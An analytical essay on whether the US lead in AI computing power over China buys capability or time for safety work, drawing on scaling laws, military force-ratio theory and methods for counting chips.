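# Does a lead in computing power give a lead in AI capability, or more time for safety?

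## The question and the four quantities it joins

Compute, short for computing power, is the processing capacity that AI developers use to train models, run research experiments and serve users. The United States has far more of it than China, its nearest rival. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the advantage at about nine to one, while Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly seven to one. The gap between the two countries' best models looks much smaller. Wang estimates that American labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs and results of AI development, finds that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023.

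These figures seem inconsistent. Seven months may be a long time in a field that moves this fast, chips may matter less than their number suggests, or Chinese developers may have found other ways of keeping up. The explanation matters for safety because whoever has a lead may be able to use it to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading American labs, and whether such a lab can reasonably slow down depends partly on how soon somebody else would overtake it.

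### Compute and its uses

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name three technical inputs to an AI system: data, algorithms and compute. Algorithms specify the operations to perform on the data, and chips carry them out. Because chips are physical, officials can count them and stop them at a border, whereas data, algorithms and finished models can be copied about as easily as any other file. That is why governments argue over chips. It also suggests a weakness in any lead built on them, since much of what chips produce can be copied and used elsewhere.

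A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, chips process large amounts of text and other data and adjust those numbers until the model performs well. Researchers measure this work in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before it answers, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. It gives an estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, the OpenAI model that started this line of work, but calls that figure speculative.

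Before a lab commits to a run of that size, it tests ideas in smaller ones. According to Epoch AI, most of the compute spending at AI labs goes on these experiments, and only a minor part on the final runs that produce the models the public sees. Labs also need compute for inference, which means running a model to answer users, and a popular service needs a great deal of it. Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, describes the effects of a compute shortage at DeepSeek, whose non-paying users in November 2026 reported daily caps, a limit on prompt length, and a sudden end to their longer conversations.

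A chip that is running a model for customers cannot be used to test a new training method at the same time. Two companies with equal compute may therefore have quite different amounts left for research if one serves many more customers.

### What a scaling law is

Developers expect a bigger training run to give a better model because performance improves predictably as compute and data grow, a regularity called a scaling law. Performance is often measured by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because nobody could predict every word. The rest shrinks by about the same proportion each time developers multiply compute by the same factor.

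Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the avoidable loss. A starting loss of 1.00 falls to 0.80 after the first increase and to 0.64 after the second. The second increase requires adding ten times as much compute as the first but reduces the loss by less. If a leader always has ten times its rival's compute, the gap between their losses starts at 0.20 (1.00 against 0.80) and narrows to 0.16 (0.80 against 0.64) once both have grown tenfold.

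The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) reports a more lopsided version of this contest, in which one developer's training budget grows exponentially and the other's stays at $1,000. The richer developer pulls ahead at first, but the gap in loss later closes as chips and methods improve for everyone and each extra dollar brings a smaller gain. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the gap in loss shrinks, but shows that on other measures the models with the most compute extend their lead indefinitely. Users care about the tasks a model can finish, and the number of those tasks may rise a lot when loss falls only a little.

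### Getting more from the same chips

AI progress is usually explained by two factors, compute and algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress means better methods and data, which reach the same capability with less compute. The standard example is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its inventors had about as much data and compute as earlier researchers, as Sastry and colleagues note, but their design used both far more efficiently.

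To put the two halves on one scale, analysts speak of effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress:

effective compute = raw compute × efficiency of methods and data

If DeepSeek-R1 matched o1 with a tenth of the raw compute, then DeepSeek's methods were ten times as efficient and the two models had equal effective compute. That comparison is very uncertain because the figure for o1 is a guess, R1 came close on only some tests, and R1 came later, when its makers already knew the approach could work. The same multiplication applies when comparing rivals overall. A leader with nine times the raw compute has only three times the effective compute if the follower's methods are three times as efficient. If both sides instead adopt the same improvement, the leader keeps its ninefold advantage. Epoch AI argues that ingenuity can close the gap only if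 the improvement helps the side with fewer chips more than it helps the other.

Finding better algorithms takes experiments, and experiments take compute. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter controls on chip sales to China, argues that a compute advantage should therefore compound, because more chips allow more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and models that increasingly do research themselves speed up this cycle. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that such controls would hold back, but that doesn't determine whether the mechanism is real. How strong the mechanism will become is disputed. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), a note on American technology controls, says the fundamental question is whether AI that builds its own successors would give the front-runner a decisive lead or would take effect gradually.

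Followers also have cheaper ways to improve than doing their own research. One is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Epoch AI gives results for small Qwen2.5 models after training on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. A version with 7 billion parameters came close to R1, which uses 37 billion at any one moment, on a test of mathematics problems (92.8% against 97.3%), but scored well below it on hard science questions (49.1% against 71.5%). Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of distilling its models and other American companies' models on a large scale, through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

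A follower doesn't need to train its own model if it can use an open-weight one. The developer publishes the trained parameters, as DeepSeek did with R1, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The developer cannot recall a published model, and anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards. For some dangers, then, the relevant follower is anyone with enough chips to run the model.

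### From a ratio to a safety margin

The hope that compute will pay for safety rests on a chain of four quantities, each inferred from the one before.

The compute ratio is one side's compute divided by the other's. People infer a capability gap from a high ratio. The gap is how much more the leader's models can do than the follower's on some stated measure. People then infer time from the gap, but two measures of time are easy to confuse. Lag is how long ago the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present capability if the leader stopped advancing. Epoch AI's figure of seven months is a lag. A company considering slowing down needs to know the catch-up time, which could be shorter because the follower already knows what is possible and may have the leader's outputs to learn from.

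The last quantity in the chain is the safety margin, which is the time a leader can spend on safety before the follower catches up, minus the time the safety work needs. If the follower would catch up in seven months and the work takes four, the margin is three months. If the work takes a year, the margin is minus five months, so the lead is too short even though the leader is ahead in compute, capability and time.

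Any one of these links can fail even if the others hold. The ratio may be wrong because a country can use chips located abroad. Anthropic cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which a count of the chips inside China would miss. A US rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to stop such rentals. A developer with plenty of compute may also fail to produce the best model. Epoch AI suspects this happened with Grok 3 and Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI, which were probably inefficient for their size.

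A capability gap, in turn, may give the leader very little time. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy the secrets behind it or steal the weights overnight. Stealing weights does not take seven months of research. Finally, a leader may have the time but not use it for safety, since having more chips does not make a developer willing to hold back a suspect model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that keeping control of a model depends in part on developers holding back suspect models, by choice or under compulsion.

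### Countries and companies

So far "side" has mostly meant a country, but companies within one country also compete, above all the American labs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes this rivalry as an outright race for market share and investors' money. The chain also applies to competing companies, but with different numbers.

No single company can use all of a country's computing power. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) makes this point in its title. Five large American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Of the leading labs that Wang names, only Google DeepMind belongs to one of these firms. The ratio of nine between the countries falls to about 3.5 when Parrack compares one leading American lab with a Chinese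 counterpart. Comparing other companies can raise the ratio instead. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

A country's lead also differs from a company's lead, and this difference may matter more for safety. By Epoch AI's measure, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, so the leading company's closest competitor may well be American too. A seven-month US lead over China doesn't protect Anthropic from being overtaken by OpenAI. If Anthropic stopped for four months to work on safety, an American competitor could pass it while the national lead stayed the same. A national lead gives time for safety only if a law or an agreement between companies also binds domestic competitors.

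### Two answers

People who accept the same ratio and the same lag still disagree about what a lead does for safety.

One view is that a lead gives more time for safety. Anthropic argues that when a follower is close behind, companies feel pressed to release models before taking prudent precautions, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground. It argues that a lead of one to two years would ease that pressure and give the United States more influence over how China handles the risks.

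On the other view, a lead, or the pursuit of one, mostly makes both sides race harder. The side behind has strong reason to speed up and to build the chips its rival withholds, while the leader's customers and shareholders expect it to stay ahead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States won the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and why anyone should assume that Americans would still control an AI powerful enough to provide it.

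## What military analysts learned about counting forces

Inferring a lead in AI from nine times the compute is like predicting which army will win from the armies' sizes. Military planners base that prediction on the force ratio, which is the size of one army divided by the size of its opponent, and over more than a century they have often seen it fail. Some of their arguments about it are mathematical and concern how strongly numbers affect the result, while others concern what else an analyst has to compare.

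### Lanchester's two laws

Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, published the best-known equations of combat in 1916, and M. Osipov independently developed similar ones in Russia. The university lecture notes *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* derive two laws from different assumptions about how soldiers shoot.

Let A and B be the numbers of soldiers still fighting in two armies. Per unit of time, each soldier in the first army puts *a* opponents out of action, and each soldier in the second puts *b* out of action. Neither army gets reinforcements, and both fight until one is gone.

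Suppose that soldiers can see their targets, and that several can aim at the same one. An army's losses then depend only on how many opponents are shooting at it:

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the armies change, and the minus signs mean that they shrink. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves aA dA = bB dB. Adding up the losses since the start, when the armies numbered A₀ and B₀, gives:

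a(A₀² − A²) = b(B₀² − B²)

Under the square law, an army's fighting strength is the effectiveness of its individual soldiers multiplied by the square of their number, and the army with the larger product wins.

If 2,000 soldiers fight 1,000 equally good ones, *a* and *b* are equal and cancel. When the smaller army reaches zero, A² = 2,000² − 1,000² = 3,000,000, so the larger army has about 1,732 soldiers left. It has lost about 268 and its opponent 1,000. The losses are so uneven because the larger army's advantage grows during the battle. By the time the smaller army is down to 500, the larger still has about 1,803, and the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 3.6.

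Now suppose that neither side can see the other, and both fire into the area where they believe the enemy to be. A shot is more likely to hit somebody if the area holds more people, so losses depend on the size of both armies:

dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

Dividing as before leaves a dA = b dB, and therefore:

a(A₀ − A) = b(B₀ − B)

This is the linear law. The same 2,000 soldiers now finish with 1,000, because each side loses one soldier for every one it puts out of action. The linear law also holds when soldiers fight one-to-one duels, for instance in a narrow pass where the larger army's extra soldiers have to wait.

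A smaller army can make up for its size with better soldiers, but how much better they must be depends on the law. To draw against twice its number, it needs soldiers twice as effective under the linear law and four times as effective under the square law. Against three times its number, they must be three or nine times as effective. *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* gives an example with 1,000 rifles on one side and 200 machine guns on the other, each gun with the firepower of 25 rifles. The guns have five times the total firepower, but five riflemen can aim at each gun, so a gun lasts only a fifth as long as a rifle. Each gun therefore does five times a rifle's damage before it is destroyed, instead of 25 times, which makes the two sides exactly equal.

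The laws also differ on whether keeping an army together gives it an advantage. Suppose 2,000 soldiers fight two armies of 1,000, one after the other. Under the square law, they have 1,732 soldiers left after destroying the first army and 1,414 after destroying the second. If the two smaller armies had joined up, the battle would have been a draw. Under the linear law, the 2,000 soldiers gain nothing by fighting the two armies separately.

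Real fights can mix aimed and blind fire. In 1962 S. J. Deitchman modelled an ambush in which the ambushers aim at visible targets while the troops under attack fire blindly into the surroundings. If ten ambushers are each a thousand times as good at hitting an opponent as the hundred troops they attack, they destroy all hundred and keep five of their own, despite starting outnumbered ten to one.

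Armies have built rules of thumb on similar reasoning. *Comparing Force Ratios to Casualty Exchange Ratios* (Lawrence, 2009) traces one to a 1958 US Army manual, which told umpires in exercises that a force advancing with a five-to-one advantage would suffer about a fifth of the enemy's losses. The square law gives the same ratio for equally effective soldiers, but only until the odds change. Lawrence found three versions of such a rule.

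Joshua Epstein, an American defence analyst, objected that the armies in Lanchester's equations never withdraw, whatever their losses, and so cannot give up ground to gain time. He also objected that the equations set no limit on how many soldiers can usefully fire at one target, so extra troops keep adding to the advantage however crowded the battlefield becomes. Horwood, MacKay and Price tested the square law against data from several air campaigns, the type of combat where theorists most expected it to apply, and found that it did not hold and that attack and defence followed different patterns. The equations are still a good way to see how much depends on the exponent, but the exponent for any real contest has to come from evidence.

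### The three-to-one rule

Planners often use a simpler rule, that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. The usual reason is that defenders have prepared positions and good ground. Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, calculates that if the square law also holds, each defender must be nine times as effective as each attacker for both armies to shrink at the same percentage rate at three-to-one odds. With that advantage, the attacker's percentage loss rate divided by the defender's is 9/F², where F is the ratio of attackers to defenders. The result is 1 at three to one and 4 at 1.5 to one, so at the lower ratio the attacking army shrinks four times as fast in percentage terms as the defending one.

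The rule became a matter of public policy in the 1980s. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist, argued in *Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe* (1982) that NATO could stop a conventional attack by the Warsaw Pact, the alliance led by the Soviet Union. If he was right, the West had less need to build up its armies or rely on nuclear weapons. He put the Pact's advantage at 2.8 to one in artillery, 2.5 to one in tanks and only 1.2 to one in soldiers, so the starting ratio depended on what he counted. He also considered how fast each side could mobilise, how German towns and terrain would channel an attack, and whether rigid Soviet command would let junior officers exploit a gap in the line.

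Epstein criticized the 3-1 rule in the journal *International Security* in 1988, citing battle data collected by the military historian Trevor Dupuy. Mearsheimer questioned Dupuy's data and conclusions, and Dupuy published a rebuttal in 1989. According to the Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016), the journal's editors then ended the debate.

Mearsheimer replied that his critics had tested the wrong thing. He meant the rule as a rough guide to a single breakthrough battle, in which one army assaults another of similar quality in prepared positions, not as a forecast for a whole front or every kind of engagement. This is a fair reply, but it makes the overall ratio less reassuring for the defender. Suppose a front has ten sectors with one defending unit in each, and the attacker has 15 units. He can put three units on each of three sectors, which gives him three to one there,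 and use the other six to keep the remaining defenders busy. He then satisfies the rule everywhere he makes a serious attack, with an overall advantage of only 1.5 to one.

Davis finds that the break-even ratio for a large theatre such as Central Europe is closer to 1.5 to one than to three to one. In mobile fighting, where the defender has no special advantage, he puts it at perhaps 0.8 or 0.9 to one, so an attacker who chooses his ground well can succeed while slightly outnumbered. Much depends on how quickly the defender can move reserves to the threatened sectors, which a count of the two armies doesn't show.

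Epstein's alternative, the adaptive dynamic model, lets both sides change their behaviour as losses mount. As *Epstein's Adaptive Model of War* sets it out, the analyst first chooses an exchange ratio, meaning the number of attackers lost for each defender lost, and a daily loss rate that each side will tolerate. The attacker presses harder if yesterday's losses were below the tolerable level and eases off if they were above it:

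pressure today = pressure yesterday × (1 − attacker's loss rate yesterday) / (1 − tolerable loss rate)

If the defenders lost more yesterday than they would tolerate, they withdraw faster today. Withdrawal reduces the fighting and therefore the losses on both sides.

Two runs of this model start with 500,000 troops on each side and an exchange ratio of 1.1. In the first, the attacker will tolerate losing 60% of his force in a day and the defender 30%. The attacker loses only 10% on the first day, so he increases the pressure. His daily losses reach about 44% by the third day, and the defender begins to withdraw on the fourth. In the second run, each side will tolerate losing only 10% in a day, but the attacker starts harder and loses 20%. By the second day he is already easing off, and the defender starts to withdraw. An analyst who knew only the force ratio, which is one to one in both runs,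 could not have told them apart.

Epstein's model addresses his complaints about Lanchester, but it needs more assumptions. Analysts can't measure an army's tolerance for losses from satellite photographs, and the exchange ratio is part of what they wanted to find out.

Historical battles provide a partial check on this. According to the US Army's manual FM 6-0, defenders have historically won half the time against odds of three to one. Christopher Lawrence, who directs the Dupuy Institute, tested that claim in 2019 on 672 engagements from the institute's division-level database. The table shows his results for odds of one to two and above.

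| Attackers per defender, 1904–1991 | Attacker won | Engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.99 | 42% | 77 |
| 1.00–1.49 | 55% | 150 |
| 1.50–1.99 | 59% | 123 |
| 2.00–2.49 | 71% | 56 |
| 2.50–2.99 | 83% | 53 |
| 3.00–3.49 | 69% | 48 |
| 3.50–3.98 | 77% | 30 |
| 4.06–5.87 | 65% | 66 |
| 6.06–7.90 | 88% | 17 |
| 8.20–17.87 | 100% | 22 |

Attackers had an even chance of winning at roughly equal numbers, so the manual's claim is wrong. Numbers did help, and at more than eight to one they seem to have been decisive. Between those ratios, success did not rise steadily with numbers. Attackers did better at just under three to one than at four or five to one. Part of the reason is that the data include small probing attacks by large forces, but the drop in success remained when Lawrence removed 102 doubtful cases.

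Older battles fit the pattern even less well. In the Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900* (2019), outnumbered attackers won 54% of the time, and attackers with a little over twice the defender's numbers won 50%. At Buena Vista in 1847, a Mexican army that outnumbered the Americans almost three to one attacked and lost. Lawrence attributes the pattern to commanders choosing when to attack. An outnumbered general tends to attack only if he has better troops, higher morale or a better position, and a general may gather five times the defender's numbers because the defences are strong. The percentages therefore don't show how much one more division would improve a commander's chances.

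### Biddle and the use of forces

In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle, a political scientist who had taken part in the debates of the 1980s, tried to explain what the ratios leave out. He argues that victory depends above all on how an army uses its forces, which he calls force employment. Since the First World War, firepower has been so deadly that troops who mass in the open die in great numbers, however large their force. Successful armies adopted what Biddle calls the modern system. Attackers spread out, use cover and advance in small groups while artillery and other weapons force the defenders to stay down. Defenders hide, arrange their positions in depth and hold reserves back. Larger numbers and better weapons still help, but how much depends on whether each side has mastered these methods.

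Biddle tested the argument on battles where the usual theories make a clear prediction. In March 1918 Germany attacked the British in France with a modest advantage in numbers, at a time when the available weapons had favoured defenders for more than three years. The theories suggest another stalemate, but the Germans broke through. Biddle credits their new infantry methods and a British defence that lacked depth. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen, in Operation Goodwood, with a large superiority in tanks and aircraft. The theories predict success, but the attack failed. Biddle's explanation is that the German defences were deep and the British tanks advanced in exposed masses with too little support.

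His third case was the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition destroyed much of the Iraqi army with very light losses. Many observers credited technology. Biddle simulated the battle of 73 Easting on a computer. In the real battle, American armoured cavalry had overwhelmed part of Iraq's Republican Guard. When the simulated Iraqis prepared their positions properly, American losses rose sharply even though the Americans kept their modern equipment. He concluded that advanced weapons had made Iraqi mistakes very damaging, and would have achieved much less against an enemy who didn't make them.

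He also used statistics on wars and battles. Standard measures of material strength, such as the size of the armed forces, predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars little better than a coin toss. The small set of Gulf War engagements in the Dupuy Institute's *Post-World War II Cases from the Division-level Database* (2019) gives his view limited support. Attackers with between 0.64 and 1.16 times the defender's strength won four times out of five, while one of the two attacks at slightly over three to one, made by Iraq, failed.

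Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, asked in his 2005 review whether Biddle had produced a theory of war or only of battle, since a side can win its battles and still fail to achieve its aims. In another review, Michael Horowitz and Stephen Rosen questioned whether his emphasis on continuity left enough room for a real revolution in military technology. Horowitz and Ryan Grauer later tested the modern system on a wider set of cases and found support for it.

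Judging force employment before the fighting starts is a harder problem for anyone using the theory. A historian who knows that an army lost can easily find its mistakes, but an analyst in peacetime must rely on exercises, manuals and the army's past record, and decide how far to trust them.

### Marshall and net assessment

One response to these difficulties is to compare rivals much more broadly instead of looking for a formula. The Pentagon calls this net assessment. Its founder, Andrew Marshall, began as an analyst at RAND, a research institute that works for the US government. In *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, Marshall (1966) described lists of soldiers and weapons as an evasion of the problem, because they don't show how one country's forces would fare against another's. In 1940, for example, Germany quickly defeated French and British forces that were about equal to its own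 in numbers and equipment. Marshall argued that a country has power only against a particular opponent in a particular situation.

He wasn't even sure that one could rank countries by power. A could be stronger than B, and B stronger than C, without A being stronger than C, since each pair would fight in a different place and in a different way. An analyst also can't simply add up the forces of allies, because they have different training and equipment and may want different things in a crisis.

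Marshall described a better measure, a set of maps showing how many units the United States and China could each keep supplied at various places in Asia. Contrary to what many people assumed, the line where the two could support equal forces ran well into the continent, even near India's northern border. The maps took account of roads, bases and distance, which a count of total forces would have left out.

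Marshall also objected to treating governments as if they were single, sensible people. He and his colleague Joseph Loftus studied how Soviet forces had developed since 1945, but could not explain those forces as the product of a coherent plan. A Soviet tank marshal who argued against missiles was probably speaking for the tank forces, which wanted their share of the budget. Players who designed forces in a RAND planning game got rid of obsolete systems faster, and spent their money better, than real military organisations do. Real organisations keep what they have and often copy the enemy, a habit Marshall called a symmetry syndrome. If the enemy buys bombers, they buy bombers, although air defences might be a better answer.

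In 1973 the Pentagon set up an Office of Net Assessment under Marshall, who ran it for 42 years. In a 1972 memorandum he had defined a net assessment as "a careful comparison of U.S. weapon systems, forces, and policies" with those of other countries. He wanted it to cover doctrine, training, supply, costs and how each side designs and buys its weapons. It was to be diagnostic, identifying where each side was efficient or inefficient and leaving the choice of policy to others.

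The office favoured simple methods. Its analysts followed trends over many years, because a ratio at one date doesn't show whether the weaker side is catching up. They looked for asymmetries, meaning differences in the rivals' strengths, fears and spending habits. They also used scenarios and war games, in which people play the rivals and work through a crisis step by step. The players find out which of their assumptions matter, although a game can't predict a war.

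An early forecast at RAND shows why analysts should consider an organization's habits. Analysts expected the Soviet Union to move its bombers to bases deep in the interior, along the Trans-Siberian Railway, where American aircraft would have more trouble reaching them. That would have been sensible, but the Soviet air force kept using its vulnerable airfields near the border, which it had built when its bombers had a shorter range.

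The best-known application concerns Soviet air defence. Analysts at Marshall's office noticed that the Soviet Union responded to better American bombers by building more anti-aircraft missiles to protect its enormous border. These missiles were a poor use of money because they had only one purpose and couldn't stop American ballistic missiles, which could already destroy Soviet cities. The United States could therefore make its rival waste money by building bombers, which it had other reasons to want because they could serve in many kinds of war.

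Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States spends an extra $1 billion on bombers and the Soviet Union responds by spending $3 billion on air defence. In a count of weapons, the new missiles would add to Soviet strength, but in a net assessment most of the $3 billion would be a loss, because the Soviet Union could have spent it on something more dangerous to the United States.

It is less clear how much credit the strategy deserves. Marshall dates the strong Soviet emphasis on air defence to Stalin's time, long before his office existed. That supports his view that the habit was lasting and predictable, but it also means that much of the spending would have happened without the strategy. A strategy that exploits a rival's fear of attack is also dangerous, because frightened leaders may mistake a false alarm for a real attack.

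Critics of net assessment complain that they can't check it, because the office's assessments were secret. Outsiders have had to judge the method largely by its reputation. The National Interest's *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall*, a sceptical review of a biography of Marshall, quotes the biographers' own suggestion that the best view of how the office operated may come from work done elsewhere by people he had mentored.

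The method also relies heavily on judgement. Two teams with the same evidence may choose different asymmetries and reach different conclusions, and there is no agreed way to decide between them. The review accuses Marshall of hedging. By 1999 he had spent almost twenty years studying the "revolution in military affairs", the idea that new technology was transforming war, and the review cites his admission that year that analysts still lacked a framework for measuring the effects of information warfare. Nobody knows whether Mearsheimer, Epstein or Marshall's office judged the balance in Europe best, because NATO and the Warsaw Pact never fought.

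These faults are serious if net assessment is used to forecast, but they matter less if it is used to find what a ratio leaves out. Anyone can then look for the missing facts and argue about them in public.

### Questions for a compute count

A net assessor would ask what a compute ratio is for before calculating it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, takes this approach to American competitiveness in AI. It tells analysts to choose an outcome first and then look for two kinds of evidence: drivers, which help bring the outcome about, and signals, which show progress towards it. If the outcome is a more capable model, compute is a driver and the model's test results are a signal. If the outcome is time for safety work, compute and test results are at most drivers, and the analyst must also find out whether the leader would use the time.

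The ratio between two forces depends on what is counted. Mearsheimer got 2.8 from artillery and 1.2 from soldiers, and a compute ratio will likewise change if it leaves out older chips or chips that a company rents abroad. The ratio between two countries can also differ greatly from the ratio between their leading labs, and either could be the right one to use, depending on the purpose. Davis's attacker needed only a small overall advantage because he could mass his forces where they mattered most. A country with less total compute could similarly match its rival in one large training run, if its companies were able and willing to pool their chips.

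Results also depend on how each side uses its chips. The armies Biddle studied got very different results from similar weapons, and two labs with equal compute may differ as much in how well they choose their experiments. Marshall would add that neither a lab nor a government makes decisions as one person would. Someone has to divide the chips between research, products and safety, and the split may depend more on each department's influence than on any strategy.

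The analyst also has to specify the opponent and the situation. A ratio that is reassuring against a Chinese lab may matter little against an American competitor, and not at all against someone who misuses an open-weight model.

Finally, a count must specify the period it covers. Marshall thought that existing programmes made a rival's forces fairly predictable for four or five years, and that forecasting further ahead required understanding how the rival makes decisions. GAO asks what a country has now and whether it can sustain and improve its position. For compute, that means looking at chips on order, new factories and power supplies as well as the chips already running, and at how quickly each side's total is growing.

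One limit of the military comparison is that Lanchester's square law depends on attrition. The larger army removes its opponent's soldiers faster than it loses its own, so its advantage grows as the battle goes on. AI companies don't destroy one another's chips. If one company has 9,000 chips and another has 1,000, the smaller one still has its 1,000 after a year of competition, and can buy more. So the square law doesn't justify treating nine times the compute as 81 times the strength. The research elasticity, which is how much faster research goes with more compute, has to be measured, and doubling the compute may well make research less than twice as fast.

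The other difference is that an AI follower can copy the leader faster than one army can copy another. The methods that Biddle describes have been public knowledge since 1918, but many armies still can't use them, because they require years of training and junior officers who can act on their own. An AI developer can learn from a published method within weeks, and can also use distillation or an open-weight model, so the leader's progress improves the follower too. Neither Lanchester's nor Epstein's equations of combat can represent this, because they have no term that raises one side's effectiveness as the other side's grows.

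## Counting compute: one rivalry, many ratios

In a December 2026 report for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, Pilz and Khan project four compute ratios between the United States and China at the end of 2026.

| What they count | United States to China |
|---|---|
| Chips located in each country | about 11 to 1 |
| Chips by the country of the firm using them | 8.1 to 1 |
| Compute of each country's top five developers | 10 to 1 (80% interval: 6 to 18) |
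| Memory bandwidth instead of processing speed | 6.2 to 1 |

The interval means that they see an 80% chance that the true ratio for the developers is between 6 and 18. People can accurately quote 11 to argue that China is far behind, or 6.2 to argue that it is close. The ratio also depends on whether one counts all of a country's chips or only those it adds in a year, and whether one counts all uses or only research.

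### How analysts count chips

AI chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them means little. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia, the leading American designer, began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

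Owners rarely publish how many chips they have, so analysts have to work it out from other evidence. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, did this for a site in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips. They bought satellite images, measured the cooling units on and around the buildings, and estimated how much heat those units could remove. From this they estimated that the computers in four buildings could use about 286 megawatts of electrical power. They left out similar buildings with few cooling towers, because AI servers run far hotter than ordinary ones and need more cooling. Water vapour and moving fans suggested that most of the four buildings were already operating.

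Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were available when each building at the site opened. It estimates that 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones are in operation. Each 910C is worth about 0.76 of an H100, and the total comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power. But the 90% interval for Horinger's current total runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so the ratio could be anywhere from 8 to 31 even if the figure for Colossus 2 were exact. The report projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

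The conversion itself adds some error. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) rates Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, at half an H100 and a seventh of Nvidia's B300. Cottier and Bye value a B300 at about 2.5 H100s, which would make half an H100 a fifth of a B300. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also puts the gap between the best American chips and Huawei's at about five times. The ratios probably differ because chips speed up by different amounts when they work with less precise numbers, so the result depends on the precision the analyst chooses.

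An H100-equivalent also measures only how fast a chip can calculate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the unit but warns against relying on calculation speed alone. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to keep fetching the model's parameters from memory, and a fast processor may spend much of its time waiting for them. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can fetch per second, then matters more than calculation speed. Nvidia's H100 and H200 have the same processor, so a count in H100-equivalents treats them as equal, but IFP explains that the H200 runs models better because it has more and better memory.

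Pilz and Khan's ratio is lower for memory bandwidth partly because US export rules set a threshold for processing performance. Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, to comply with the rules, and a chip designed that way can still have fast memory. The memory bandwidth ratio, 6.2 to 1, is probably the better guide to capacity for serving users. Memory bandwidth also matters for research, because developers now train models partly by having them write many long answers and rewarding the good ones.

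### Chips that a national count misses

Compute is easiest to count by location because customs officials record chips that cross borders. Using such records, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one.

Pilz and Khan's ratio of American to Chinese compute falls from 11 to 8.1 when they count by user instead of location, because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. If the American total were the same in both counts, Chinese companies would be using about 36% more compute than China contains (11 ÷ 8.1 = 1.36). The true figure may be higher, because American companies also use chips abroad.

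Renting chips over the internet was possible because export rules applied only to shipping them. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China gets round the controls through the cloud and also buys many advanced chips lawfully. In May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment described a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that would redefine exports to include remote use. Regulators could then require cloud companies to check who their customers and end users are, and could penalise companies at home or abroad that didn't comply.

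Under the rule of 16 November, as Lim describes it, data centres outside the United States may not use advanced AI chips to provide computing power to companies headquartered in China. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that Chinese developers have long relied on the tactics that Washington and American AI companies are now trying to stop. If the rule worked perfectly, the ratio by user would rise towards the ratio by location. If Chinese firms rented through intermediaries, that ratio would barely change but would be harder to measure.

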